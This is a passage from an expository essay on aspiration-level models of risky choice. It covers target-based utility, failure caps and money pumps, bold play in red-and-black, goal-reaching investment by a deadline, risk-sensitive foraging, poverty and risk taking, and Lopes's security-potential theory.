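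In their example, a lottery pays between $0 and $200, with amounts near $100 the most likely, and its expected utility for a strongly risk-averse person is about 0.9. The certainty equivalent is about $77, and the aspiration equivalent is about $44 because the lottery pays at least $44 nine times out of ten. Both figures rise towards the mean of $100 as the person becomes less risk-averse. The definition requires a lottery with a continuous range of outcomes. Lottery B can meet a target only with probability 1, 0.5 or 0, so no target gives it the probability of 0.158 that a person with square-root utility would require.

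Abbas and Matheson propose the aspiration equivalent for companies that manage by targets. A manager whose bonus depends on reaching a fixed target will choose the project most likely to reach it, which may not be the project the owner prefers. If the owner instead gives each project its own aspiration equivalent as a target, the manager's chance of success on each project equals the owner's expected utility, so both rank the projects the same way. In one example, a manager with a $3 million revenue target discovers a project that is almost certain to beat it. If the company's attitude to risk stays the same, the target rises to $4.1 million, which the manager has about a 95% chance of reaching.

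To set the targets, the owner must know the utility function and the probabilities for every project, and could use them to choose the best project directly. Abbas and Matheson also assume that the owner and manager agree on the probabilities, but a manager who can make the forecasts look worse gets an easier target.

They also disagree with Castagnoli and LiCalzi about how to interpret the mathematics. In their view, a utility function describes only preferences, and treating it as a belief about some target confuses what a person wants with what the person thinks will happen. The target reading is natural for a debtor with an uncertain debt, who really does hold such a belief, but it is hard to say what the uncertain target would be for someone who just enjoys a second car less than the first.

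### A bonus for success

Most people with a goal also care about money above and below it. Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, combine the two concerns by adding the overall chances of success and failure to expected utility. With a weight s on success and a weight f on failure, the value of a lottery is

V(X) = EU(X) + s·P(X ≥ t) − f·P(X < t).

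This is the expected value of a new utility function, equal to u(x) + s at or above t and u(x) − f below it. The person still maximises expected utility, but with a utility function that jumps by s + f at the target. Since the probabilities of success and failure sum to 1, only the size of the jump affects choices, and we can call it a bonus b for success. The weights s and f matter separately only if an outcome of exactly t counts as neither success nor failure.

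If the target is 1,000 and basic utility is x/1,000, the person maximises expected value when there is no bonus. With a bonus of b, A scores 0.9, B scores 0.5(1 + b) and C scores 0.1(10 + b). B scores higher than A when b exceeds 0.8, and higher than C when b exceeds 1.25.

| Bonus b | A | B | C | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | C |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | C |
| 1.25 | 0.9 | 1.125 | 1.125 | B or C |
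| 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | B |

The person chooses B only if the bonus for reaching 1,000 is worth more than 1,250, not counting the money itself. Counting both the money and the bonus also removes the ties between dominated and dominating lotteries, because the utility function now slopes upwards on both sides of the jump.

Arzac's penalty for ruin is the same model with a straight-line utility. Arzac uses a proof by Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, that an investor who looks only at expected wealth and the chance of ruin, and who accepts the axioms, must trade one against the other at a constant rate. Mixing two portfolios averages both quantities, so any other rule for trading them off would violate independence. Such an investor who starts above the survival level refuses every fair bet that carries a risk of ruin, but always invests something in a favourable asset.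 Below the survival level the same investor gambles, which Markowitz thought was a defect of the model. Arzac replied that gambling can be sensible for people trying to reach subsistence or a much higher level of wealth, and cited research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors.

A jump in utility at the target reverses a person's attitude to risk there. Suppose a person with the bonus can choose between a sure amount and a gamble on 900 or 1,100 with the same mean. If the mean is 950, the sure amount misses the target and the gamble reaches it a quarter of the time, so the person gambles. If the mean is 1,050, the sure amount reaches the target and the gamble misses it a quarter of the time, so the person takes the sure amount. Alaoui and Penta separate this pattern into two attitudes. "Failure avoidance" means taking some risk to get out of a failure even when the success on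 offer is tiny. "Success attachment" means taking some risk to avoid a failure even when it is only just below the target. Alaoui and Penta prove that a person can have both attitudes only if utility jumps at the target. A person with the kinked S-shaped curve of prospect theory has the first but not the second.

The size and distance of the goal affect which gambles appeal. Aristidou, Giga and colleagues (2025) analysed this in *Aspirational utility and investment behavior* for investors who can choose among fair bets of different shapes. A person with 900 who wants 1,000 can stake everything on a fair bet that succeeds 90% of the time. If the same person wants 10,000, the fair bet succeeds only 9% of the time. Investors with nearby goals therefore prefer a large chance of a small gain, and investors with distant goals prefer long shots. A larger bonus makes investors choose bets with a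 better chance of success, although they have less left if they fail.

The model makes it harder to tell from someone's choices why they avoid risk. Davies, in *Rethinking Risk*, also treats risk as the chance of missing one's aspirations while staying within expected utility, and argues that economists may have mistaken this concern for loss aversion or for the curvature of the utility function. When only a few choices are observed, a jump in utility can produce the same ones as a steep curve, so an experimenter has to place outcomes very close to the suspected target to tell them apart. Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, did this at zero, where researchers often assume the target lies, and found no support for a jump.

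### A cap on failure

Some aspiration rules conflict with expected utility, including Telser's, which caps the probability of failure. Suppose an investor maximises the mean among lotteries that fail at most 5% of the time. X has a mean of 100 and fails 4% of the time, while Y has a mean of 90 and never fails. The cap allows both, so the investor chooses X. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the investor gets the chosen lottery or a lottery Z, which has a mean of 80 and fails 8% of the time. The overall probability of failure is 6% with X and 4% with Y, so the cap rules out X and the investor chooses Y. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers X to Y would still choose X, because the coin toss adds the same chance of Z to both options.

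| Option | Mean | Chance of failure | Within the 5% cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 4% | Yes |
| Y | 90 | 0% | Yes |
| Even mixture of X and Z | 90 | 6% | No |
| Even mixture of Y and Z | 85 | 4% | Yes |

The investor prefers X to Y but must prefer the mixture with Y to the mixture with X. The independence axiom forbids this reversal. A constant penalty for failure would not produce it, because an investor who subtracts c times the chance of failure from the mean prefers X to Y, and the mixture with X to the mixture with Y, exactly when c is below 250.

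Quantile maximisation violates independence as well. A person who maximises the median prefers a 60% chance of 150 to a sure 100. Now suppose the person has only an 80% chance of playing the chosen lottery and otherwise gets nothing. The options become a 48% chance of 150 and an 80% chance of 100. Their medians are 0 and 100, so the preference reverses.

### A target that moves with the options

The random-target theorem also fails if the target depends on the lottery as a whole, for example on its mean, because each lottery then has its own distribution of targets and, in effect, its own utility function. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, therefore treat expected utility as the special case in which the lottery and the target are independent.

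Targets of this kind can account for the Allais choices. No single utility function fits both choices, so no single belief about an independent target does either. But a person whose target is lower when the lotteries are better can make both choices. In their 1995 paper, Castagnoli and LiCalzi compare this attitude to the saying "hope for the best, prepare for the worst".

However, Bordley and LiCalzi say that people commonly do the opposite, raising their expectations when they have a promising option and lowering them when they have a poor one. If theorists are free to let targets move either way, they can fit almost any pattern of choices, so the explanation needs independent evidence of people's targets. Some of Lopes's experimental subjects did shift their targets depending on which lotteries were on offer.

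A target set by the rival option leads to the most serious conflict, a circle of preferences like the one in Samuelson's example. It can arise even when the lotteries have equal means, as these three do, each with three equally likely outcomes:

- L pays 2, 4 or 9.
- M pays 1, 6 or 8.
- N′ pays 3, 5 or 7.

Each lottery has a mean of 5. If the draws are independent, L pays more than M in five of the nine possible combinations, M pays more than N′ in five, and N′ pays more than L in five. A person who prefers the lottery more likely to pay more than the other therefore prefers L to M, M to N′ and N′ to L, which violates transitivity. The rejected lottery serves as T in each comparison, so the person uses a different utility function each time.

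The cycle disappears when all three lotteries face the same target. If the target is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9, each lottery reaches it with probability 5/9, so the three tie. The cycle also disappears in a contest against an opponent who already holds M, because M is then the target whatever the person picks. L beats M with probability 5/9 and N′ beats it with probability 4/9, so choosing L is ordinary expected-utility maximisation. Wanting to beat a rival is therefore consistent with the axioms. The cycle comes from treating the option one has just turned down as the rival.

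### Are the departures irrational?

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person paying for something they could have kept for free. In the simplest version, someone who holds L trades it for N′, trades N′ for M, and then pays a small fee to trade M for L. They prefer what they get in each trade to what they give up, but they end up with L minus the fee.

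This version fails against anyone who can see what is coming. A person who knows about all three offers can accept the first and refuse the second, and so keep N′ without paying anything. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore defends a version in which the fee comes first. Applied to the three lotteries, it runs as follows. The person holds L and knows that up to three offers will come:

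1. Pay a fee and keep L, with no further offers.
2. If the person refuses, swap L for M, with no further offers.
3. If the person refuses again, swap L for N′.

The person reasons backwards. At the third offer they would take N′, which they prefer to L. The second offer is therefore a choice between M and N′, and they would take M. That makes the first offer a choice between L minus the fee and M. For any fee below 1, L minus the fee still beats M in five cases out of nine, so they pay, even though they could have kept L for free by refusing every offer.

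One reply is that paying is sensible because the person cannot stop their later self from swapping. Gustafsson agrees that paying may be rational given the preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves. The person could rely on keeping L if their preferences were not cyclic. Another reply redescribes the outcomes, as some defenders of expected utility do with the Allais choices. On this view, "L minus a fee, when L was available free" may be worse than M, even though L minus a fee is normally better. Gustafsson answers that two outcomes should count as different only if a rational person could care about the difference. That seems right for the three lotteries, since someone who only wants the money has no reason to care which lottery they turned down.

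The cap is easier to defend, but its critics can also point to a sequence of trades. Suppose the investor will get Z if a coin lands tails and X if it lands heads. Overall, this fails 6% of the time, which is above the cap, so the investor pays a fee to replace X with Y. The coin then lands heads, which rules out Z. X by itself is within the cap and has a higher mean than Y, so the investor pays a second fee to switch back to X.

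The economist Peter Hammond identified the assumptions behind such arguments in 1988. He showed that a person must satisfy independence if they carry out the plans they make and, at each point, consider only what can still happen. He called the second condition consequentialism. The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* builds its defence on this result. An investor who gives up consequentialism can decide on Y before the toss and refuse to switch back to X after heads. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice in 1990. The investor pays no second fee and keeps the overall chance of failure at 4%.

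By Gustafsson's definition, "sophisticated" investors, who predict their own later choices and plan around them, are not safe from money pumps, though the essay also counts them as safe. Suppose a sophisticated investor already has Y for heads, but knows that after heads they will be offered a switch to X and will take it. The plan as a whole then breaks the cap, so they would pay beforehand to have the offer withdrawn. They would be paying to keep Y, which they could have kept for free by declining to switch.

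So the defence depends on resolute choice, and the dispute is about whether the investor has any reason to be resolute once the coin has landed heads. According to the essay, a person faces one overall distribution of outcomes, and how much risk to take in one part should depend on the rest, just as someone with a large safety net can safely take more risk. The analogy is imperfect because a safety net is there when the gamble fails, whereas Z and the heads lottery can never both occur. After heads, choosing Y gives up 10 in expected return because of a danger that has already passed, and X is now the better choice by the investor's own rule.

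A cap makes more sense as a promise to someone else. A pension fund that told its members the chance of failure would be at most 5% has a reason to keep to Y after heads, because a policy of switching to X would raise the chance above 5%. But the fund then cares about keeping its word as well as about returns and failures. An expected-utility theorist can include a broken promise among the outcomes, which is more reasonable here than in the case of the three lotteries, because a rational person could well care about breaking a promise.

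## Pursuing a goal over many rounds

A person with a goal can often make several bets to reach it, choosing each one after seeing how the earlier ones went. Suppose a debtor has 250, owes 1,000 by morning, and can raise money only by betting on red at roulette, which pays even money. A single bet can at most double the 250, so the debtor has to apply the probability-of-target rule to whole strategies and choose the one most likely to reach 1,000 before the money runs out.

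### Bold play

Mathematicians call this game red-and-black. The gambler wins the stake with probability p, loses it otherwise, and stops on reaching the goal or going broke. An American roulette wheel has 18 red pockets out of 38, so p is about 0.474. In 1965 Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when p is below one half, no strategy has a better chance of success than "bold play", which means staking everything on each spin, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less.

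Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, shows how to calculate the chance of success. Let x be the gambler's fortune as a share of the goal, and Q(x) the chance of success from there. If x is at most one half, the gambler stakes all of it. A win doubles it to 2x and a loss ends the game, so

Q(x) = pQ(2x).

If x is at least one half, the gambler stakes the missing 1 − x. A win reaches the goal, and a loss leaves x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1, so

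Q(x) = p + (1 − p)Q(2x − 1).

Since Q(0) = 0 and Q(1) = 1, these two equations determine Q for any starting fortune. The debtor starts at one quarter and has to win twice in a row, so Q(¼) = pQ(½) = p² = 0.224. Someone who starts with 750 stakes 250 and still has 500 to stake after a loss, so Q(¾) = p + (1 − p)p = 0.723. From one third, a win followed by a loss brings the gambler back to one third, and the equations give Q(⅓) = p²/(1 − p(1 − p)), or 0.299.

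The opposite strategy is to bet one unit at a time. From a fortune of x units and with a goal of a units, the chance of success is then

((q/p)ˣ − 1) / ((q/p)ᵃ − 1), where q = 1 − p.

For x = 250 and a = 1,000 at roulette odds, this is about 5 in 10³⁵.

The gap comes from the casino's edge, which takes an average of 2/38, or 5.3%, of every unit staked. The debtor finishes with either 1,000 or nothing, so the average final fortune is 1,000 times the chance of success. It is also 250 minus 5.3% of the average total staked. Therefore

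chance of success = (250 − 0.053 × average total staked) / 1,000.

The bold gambler stakes 250 on the first spin and, 47% of the time, another 500 on the second, for an average total of 487. Someone betting one unit at a time stakes an average total of 4,750, and the expected loss on that amount is the whole 250. The equation also shows that no strategy can succeed more than 25% of the time in an unfair game, so bold play comes within three percentage points of that limit.

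| Stake per spin | Average total staked at roulette | Chance of reaching 1,000 at roulette | Chance with the odds reversed (p = 20/38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,750 | 5 in 10³⁵ | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 4,743 | 0.03% | 92.8% |
| 50 | 2,926 | 9.6% | 46.6% |
| 250 | 722 | 21.2% | 29.1% |
| Bold play | 487 | 22.4% | 27.7% |

If the game favours the gambler, each unit staked adds to the average final fortune, so small bets become better than bold play. With the odds swapped, someone betting one unit at a time fails about four times in a trillion, while bold play fails 72% of the time. Dubins (1998) proved in *Discrete Red-and-Black with Fortune-Dependent Win Probabilities* that when bets must be whole units, the smallest bet is optimal as long as the chance of winning never falls below one half, even if that chance varies with the gambler's fortune. In an exactly fair game the strategy makes no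 difference, and anyone who starts with 250 and plays until they reach 1,000 or lose everything succeeds a quarter of the time.

Shepp (2009) notes that bold play is not the only optimal strategy in an unfair game. A gambler with 625 can stake the missing 375, or stake 125 and play boldly from 750 or 500. Both plans succeed with probability p + p²(1 − p), or 59%. If inflation raises the goal during play, the gambler has an extra reason to hurry, and bold play remains optimal for even-money bets, according to a proof cited in Chen's *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*. Shepp reports, however, that at other odds bold play is necessary from some fortunes and a mistake from others, and that nobody had found the best strategy in general.

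The debtor who plays boldly still ends up with nothing 78% of the time. Taking that risk is reasonable only if keeping the 250 would have been no use, the same condition that a single all-or-nothing choice requires.

### Reaching a goal by a deadline

Small bets in a favourable game can take a long time to reach a target. With the odds reversed, a debtor betting one unit at a time needs an average of 14,250 spins to reach 1,000. Investors have a similar problem when they need a fixed sum by a fixed date, because shares tend to rise but may not rise enough by then.

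In 1999 Browne, in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, found the policy that gives an investor the best chance. In the simplest version, the investor can hold cash or a single share, trade at any moment, and borrow freely. The share has an average return of μ a year and a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) of σ. If the interest rate is zero, the highest possible chance of turning x into b within T years is

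Φ(Φ⁻¹(x/b) + (μ/σ)√T),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the share had no upward trend, the second term would vanish and the chance would be x/b, as in a fair casino. The trend improves on that, and helps more the longer the investor has.

Suppose an investor wants to turn 250 into 1,000 using a share with a return of 8% and a volatility of 20%. The best chance of success is 39% in one year, 55% in four years and 91% in twenty-five. If the investor just put the 250 into the share and held it, the chance of reaching 1,000 at some point within four years would be only 0.4%, because the price would have to quadruple.

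The best policy copies an all-or-nothing option, a contract that pays 1,000 if the share ends above a set price and nothing otherwise. The option's price doesn't depend on the share's upward trend, because a seller can cover the risk by trading the share. Without the trend, the share would have a 25% chance of rising by at least 21% in four years, so a contract that pays 1,000 in that event costs 250. The trend raises the chance to 55%.

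An investor who can't buy such a contract can produce the same payoff by adjusting the number of shares held. In the four-year example, the investor starts by borrowing 544 and holding 794 in shares. After that, the holdings depend on the distance to the goal and the time left. With a week left and a fortune of 500, the investor would hold about 14,400 in shares, nearly 29 times that fortune. With a fortune of 990, the investor would hold about 960. No real lender would allow the 14,400 position, so the formula gives an upper limit for ordinary investors.

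Another well-known approach is to maximise long-run growth, which the physicist John Kelly proposed in 1956. This means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, with no goal or deadline. The growth-maximiser bets nothing at roulette, and always holds twice their wealth in the share, regardless of their wealth or the time left. They reach 1,000 within four years only 16% of the time, compared with 55% under Browne's policy, and their median wealth after four years is 344. But they never lose everything, whereas Browne's investor does 45% of the time. Without a deadline, the growth-maximiser's policy is also better for reaching the goal, because it has the shortest average time to 1,000, about 17 years.

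The usual objection to the probability-of-target rule also applies here, since the option pays nothing to an investor who just misses the target. *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) extends Browne's method to investors who care how far short they fall. It uses the same kind of shortfall measure as Fishburn's mean-risk model, and setting the measure's exponent to zero gives Browne's problem.

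### Animals that need to survive the night

A small bird in winter must store enough energy by dusk each day to survive until morning. In 1981 the biologist David Stephens modelled a bird that can feed at either of two sites with the same average yield, one steadier than the other.

Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, set out the model. The bird has reserves x₀, gains an average of g per hour, has s hours left, and needs reserves of xₛ at dusk. If the day's total gain is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chance of survival is

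Φ((x₀ + gs − xₛ)/σ).

If the bird expects to end the day above the threshold, the numerator is positive and a smaller σ improves its chances. If it expects to end below the threshold, a larger σ improves its chances. This is the energy-budget rule, under which the bird plays safe if the average option is enough to survive and gambles if it is not. It is Roy's safety-first rule with starvation as the disaster level.

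Suppose a bird expects to have 90 units of energy at dusk whichever of two sites it chooses, with a standard deviation of 5 at the steady site and 20 at the variable one. If it needs 80 units to survive the night, it survives 98% of the time at the steady site and 69% at the variable one. If a cold night raises the requirement to 100, its chances of survival fall to 2% and 31%.

The rule still holds if the bird can switch sites during the day, as long as it keeps comparing its expected reserves at dusk with the threshold. The value of energy is a step function only at dusk. Earlier in the day it is a smooth S-shaped curve, because a bird that is slightly short may still catch up. A bird with many nights ahead also benefits from energy above the threshold, since it starts the next day with more. Low reserves alone therefore don't justify gambling, and a hungry bird with a good morning's feeding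 ahead of it should still play safe.

Some of the best support for the rule came from an experiment with yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American birds. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes how the birds chose between a feeding station that always gave four seeds and one that gave one or seven with equal probability. They preferred the constant station at 19°C and the variable one at 1°C, when they needed more energy to keep warm.

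Later experiments have mostly failed to repeat this result. Houston and Rosenström report that when Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed the evidence in 2013, only 10 of 35 studies had found the predicted switch. Failures had also become more common over time. In some of the early successes, researchers had made the birds wait longer after a large reward to keep their overall intake constant, so the variable option varied in delay as well as amount. This was a flaw because, in the 59 studies that Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed, animals always preferred variable delays to fixed ones but were mostly risk-averse or indifferent when amounts varied. The junco experiment avoided the problem by changing the temperature instead of the feeding schedule.

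Kacelnik and Bateson think that the general pattern arises because animals perceive large amounts and long delays less precisely than small amounts and short delays. But only the foraging model explains why hunger sometimes changes an animal's preference.

The order of an animal's choices is also a problem for the rule. A bird that gambles because it is short of energy is even shorter after a loss, so it should keep gambling. Rats and monkeys often do the reverse, repeating a risky choice after a win and abandoning it after a loss. Houston and Rosenström caution that the experimenters in the 35 studies may have misjudged what the animals should do. An animal may be adapted to expect conditions quite different from those in a laboratory.

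An animal may also have more than one threshold. In Houston and Rosenström's example, surviving the night is worth 5 to the animal, and surviving with enough energy to reproduce is worth 7. A safe option guarantees survival, so it is worth 5. A moderate gamble gives survival half the time and reproduction the other half, which averages 6. A wilder gamble gives either starvation or reproduction, and averages 3.5. The moderate gamble is best, and rufous hummingbirds sometimes prefer the option of intermediate variability. Adding thresholds makes the theory more realistic but easier to fit to whatever the animal does.

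### Farmers with just enough land

Subsistence farmers face a similar risk over a whole growing season. They can grow food for themselves or a cash crop that usually earns more but exposes them to market prices. Economists have long used safety-first rules to explain why many farmers choose the food crop.

In 1974, Howard Kunreuther and Gavin Wright studied this choice among farmers in twentieth-century Bangladesh, who chose between rice and jute, and in the nineteenth-century American South, who chose between corn and cotton. *The desperation threshold* (du Buisson de Courson, 2026) reviews their findings together with other research on need and risk. A farmer's food supply varied two to three times as much from year to year with jute as with rice, and four to five times as much with cotton as with corn. In both places, medium-sized farms gave a smaller share of their land to the cash crop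 than large farms did, but the smallest farms also gave it a high share.

A safety-first rule can produce this pattern. Suppose a household needs 100 units of food a year. On a medium-sized farm, the food crop provides an average of 120 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and income from the cash crop buys an average of 130, with a standard deviation of 30. The averages and standard deviations are proportional to farm size. The farmer follows Telser's rule and chooses the crop with the highest average among those with at most a 5% chance of falling short. If neither crop qualifies, the farmer chooses the one more likely to meet the household's needs.

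| Size of farm | Chance that the food crop is enough | Chance that the cash crop is enough | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of medium | 9% | 46% | Cash crop |
| Medium | 98% | 84% | Food crop |
| Twice medium | Almost 100% | 99.6% | Cash crop |

The owner of the large farm can afford the risk, and the owner of the small one cannot afford to avoid it.

Studies of other rural people have found similar behaviour. The anthropologist Ruth Mace predicted that the poorest African herders would keep only sheep and goats, which are profitable but vulnerable to drought, and would buy the hardier camels once their herds reached a certain size. Three of the four groups she studied clearly fitted the prediction. In Madagascar, a study of 340 rural adults found that those without reliable access to food took more risks in gambles for up to a day's wages. Du Buisson de Courson warns that the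 review is not systematic and probably favours studies that fit the theory.

### The desperation threshold

Findings on poverty and risk-taking in richer countries seem to conflict. Among 17,000 Swedes, poorer people put a smaller share of their savings into risky assets. Yet in the poorest 1% of postcodes across American states with a lottery, the average adult spends $600 a year on tickets, four times as much as in the richest 1%, and the tickets return about 70 cents on the dollar.

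De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026), in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, argue that a threshold can explain why poverty leads to both caution and risk taking. Many basic needs are all-or-nothing, so a tenant who pays 90% of the rent may still lose the home. An extra dollar is therefore worth little to someone far below the threshold, a great deal to someone close to it, and less to someone well above it. People just above the threshold should be especially cautious, and people below it should accept gambles that lose money on average. The model is a form of expected utility with an S-shaped utility curve, which rises steeply near the threshold instead of jumping at a sharp target.

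The curve also affects how people weigh losses. As *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses* points out, a loss matters more than an equal gain to someone safely above a survival threshold, but less to someone below it. On this view, how strongly people react to losses depends on their circumstances and is not a fixed trait.

In laboratory games with an artificial threshold, people gamble more when the safe option would leave them below it. In *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (2025), the same three researchers tested whether this happens with real poverty. They analysed a monthly survey that followed 472 adults in France and the UK for up to a year. In each survey, participants made seven hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a sure amount, which rose from €100 to €700 in steps of €100.

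The researchers counted people as risk avoiders if they never took the gamble, even when the alternative was a sure €100. They counted people as risk takers if they took it more than four times, which meant turning down at least €500 for certain. They measured poverty objectively, by comparing household income with unavoidable costs such as rent and energy, and subjectively, by asking people to rate their own risk of destitution, of losing a suitable home and of losing a suitable job.

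| Answers | Risk takers | Risk avoiders | Variance in number of gambles taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.0% | 17.4% | 2.57 |
| Poorest 5%, objective measure | 8.4% | 34.7% | 3.51 |
| Poorest 5%, subjective measure | 12.0% | 23.7% | 3.72 |

Both extremes were more common among the poor, although the rise in risk takers on the objective measure could be due to chance. The model predicts this pattern if the poorest group contains some people just above their thresholds and others just below. The richest 5% gave less varied answers than the sample as a whole, so extreme incomes in general do not explain the spread.

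The model also predicts, more specifically, that risk taking falls as people get poorer and then rises again below the threshold. The evidence for this V-shape is weaker. The V-shape appeared when the researchers used the subjective measure and fitted two straight lines that met at a turning point, but only 3.9% of the answers were below that point. On the objective measure, risk taking did not rise significantly among the poorest. Smooth curves fitted no better than a straight line on either measure.

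A survey like this can't establish that poverty causes the gambling. Du Buisson de Courson acknowledges that people panicking for some other reason might both rate their finances as worse and take more risks. The stakes were also imaginary. When the same people's incomes fell relative to their costs, they tended to take fewer risks, which fits people being cautious above the threshold better than people being desperate below it.

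Sudden changes in people's resources give better evidence about causes, but the results are mixed. After an unexpected flood in Australia, homeowners who had lost property took more risks than neighbours whose houses were just above the waterline. In American and Japanese samples, people who depended on a monthly payment became more willing to take risks as payday approached. But a study of two groups of fairly poor Americans found no difference in risk-taking before and after payday.

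Mixed results are hard to interpret because the model allows a loss of income to increase or reduce risk taking, depending on where a person started. If researchers don't know where the threshold is, they can explain almost any result by choosing a threshold afterwards that fits it. Du Buisson de Courson replies that some patterns would still count against the model, such as people with middling resources taking the most risks. Asking people whether they can meet their basic needs also makes the prediction more specific, since their risk taking should change at the point where they say they cannot.

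In *Living on the Edge* (2026), Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues took this more direct approach, surveying 300 people in Britain and interviewing 14 people on very low incomes in France. Most people just above the threshold were cautious. Risky or antisocial behaviour, such as cheating and stealing, appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship with no outside support. People who ran short often turned to family, friends or public services, and someone who can borrow the missing part of the rent has no need to gamble for it. This support also meant that people's own income was a poor guide to what they could draw on.

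## Lopes's two-factor theory of risky choice

Lola Lopes's 1986 report *Between Hope and Fear* explains a risky choice by the person's lasting disposition towards caution or opportunity, together with the aspiration level they bring to the situation. Like a survival threshold, this theory can explain why one person gambles on some days and plays safe on others. It can also explain why two people with the same needs and options choose differently, which a survival threshold can't.

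### Motives instead of curves

Lopes began by objecting to Bernoulli's explanation of risk aversion. Suppose someone turns down an 80% chance of $4,000 for a sure $3,000. Bernoulli would say they do so because the fourth thousand feels smaller than the first, just as an extra pound of weight feels smaller when added to 10 pounds than when added to 1. This explanation doesn't require the person to fear losing, or even to notice that the gamble is risky. Later theorists put extra bends in the utility curve to allow for people who buy lottery tickets, and replaced probabilities with weights. Lopes thought these were still theories of perception, and she compared the 250 years of additions with those made to Ptolemaic astronomy.

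The complaint applies to Bernoulli's theory and prospect theory, which both use the curve as a psychological explanation. It has less force against von Neumann and Morgenstern, for whom utility can be just a summary of preferences. Lopes accepted this but replied that a summary of preferences made after the fact does not explain them.

Personality psychologists explained risky choice differently. In the 1950s David McClelland had children throw rings onto a peg from any distance they liked. John Atkinson proposed that the appeal of a throw is the strength of the motive to succeed, multiplied by the chance of success and by how satisfying success would be. If p is the chance of success and satisfaction equals 1 − p, then appeal is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half and zero when success is certain or impossible. Children with a strong motive to succeed did choose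 middle distances, though McClelland put their preferred chance nearer one in three. Children who mainly feared failure more often stood right by the peg, where failure is unlikely, or very far away, where it is no disgrace.

Those findings don't apply directly to gambling. In games of pure chance, the children with a strong motive to succeed preferred the safest bets. Lopes therefore borrowed the idea of competing motives but tested it with lotteries, where skill plays no part.

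### Security and potential

Most earlier experiments had used gambles with one or two outcomes. Lopes used lotteries with 100 tickets each and an average prize of about $100, which differed only in how the prizes were spread:

- The short shot has 31 tickets worth $130, its top prize, and progressively fewer at each lower prize, down to a single ticket worth nothing.
- The long shot has 31 tickets worth nothing and progressively fewer at each higher prize, up to a single ticket worth $439.
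- The riskless lottery pays at least $70 and at most $200.
- The peaked, rectangular and bimodal lotteries all run from nothing to $200. Most prizes are near the middle in the first, evenly spread in the second and near the two ends in the third.

To compare lotteries, Lopes used the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally a country's wealth is distributed. The curve ranks a lottery's tickets from worst to best and shows what share of the total prize money the worst 10% hold, the worst 20%, and so on. If every ticket paid $100, the worst 10% would hold 10% of the money, the worst half would hold half, and the curve would be a straight diagonal. The more unequal the prizes, the further the curve falls below that diagonal.

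The two ends of the curve can be read off from the worst and best ten tickets.

| Lottery | Share of prize money held by the worst 10 tickets | Share held by the best 10 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $100 | 10% | 10% |
| Riskless | 7.0% | 17.2% |
| Short shot | 2.8% | 13.0% |
| Long shot | 0% | 34.1% |

A person who wants security looks at the low end and prefers a curve close to the diagonal there, while a person who wants potential looks at the high end and prefers a curve far from it. They disagree about the short shot and the long shot, but both should prefer the riskless lottery to the short shot, because the riskless lottery is better at each end. In written explanations that Lopes collected from 14 graduate students, a typically cautious student and a typically adventurous one both chose the riskless lottery. When the same lotteries paid losses instead of gains, both students switched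 to the short shot, which would lose them between nothing and $130, whereas the riskless lottery would lose them between $70 and $200.

This first factor is a disposition, and Lopes thought the security motive was much more common than the potential motive. Cautious people give extra weight to bad outcomes because they want to avoid them, not because they overestimate their probability. Most people have both motives to some degree, and the weaker one determines their choice when the options differ little on the stronger one.

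The Lorenz curve also matched people's judgements of risk. In an earlier study, Lopes asked subjects which of two gain lotteries was riskier, and they nearly always picked the one whose curve was further from the diagonal at the low end. But they split about evenly when comparing riskless lotteries with short shots. When Lopes asked instead which lottery it would be riskier to pay $100 for, almost everyone named the riskless one. It guarantees $70, but 68 of its 100 tickets pay less than $100. The $100 price gave the subjects a common standard, and they no longer judged risk by low outcomes alone.

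### What people aim for

That standard is an example of the second factor, the aspiration level. Lopes described three sources for it, one of which is a judgement of what it is reasonable to hope for. A student who chose the peaked lottery over the short shot saw no reason to accept a maximum win of $130 when the peaked lottery offered a good chance of about $100 and some chance of more.

The target can also come from the other options on offer. The student whom Lopes calls subject 7 chose the riskless lottery over the short shot because it guaranteed $70, which suggests a target of no more than $70. Offered the riskless lottery or a sure $100, she took the $100 because the lottery might pay less, so her target had apparently risen to $100. The same thing happened with losses. She preferred the short shot to the long shot because with it she could lose no more than $130. But when the alternative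 to the long shot was a certain loss of $100, she chose the long shot and risked losing $439 because, she wrote, "A $100 loss up front is too hard for me to swallow."

The third source is outside demands. Lopes and a colleague had people compete for territory on a game board by choosing among moves with uncertain results. Players in a bad position near the end of a round tended to choose riskier moves. The data were not fully analysed when she wrote, but the behaviour matches the probability-of-target rule, under which a player should choose the riskier move when the safer one can no longer win.

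Although Lopes maintained in a footnote that maximising the chance of reaching an aspiration level violates the axioms of expected utility, the rule is consistent with them when the target is fixed, because it is then equivalent to maximising a step-shaped utility function. No single step function fits Subject 7's target, because it rises and falls with the alternatives.

Lopes expected cautious people to set more modest targets. The two factors are therefore not fully separate, which makes it harder to measure how much each contributes to a choice.

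### Agreement for gains, conflict for losses

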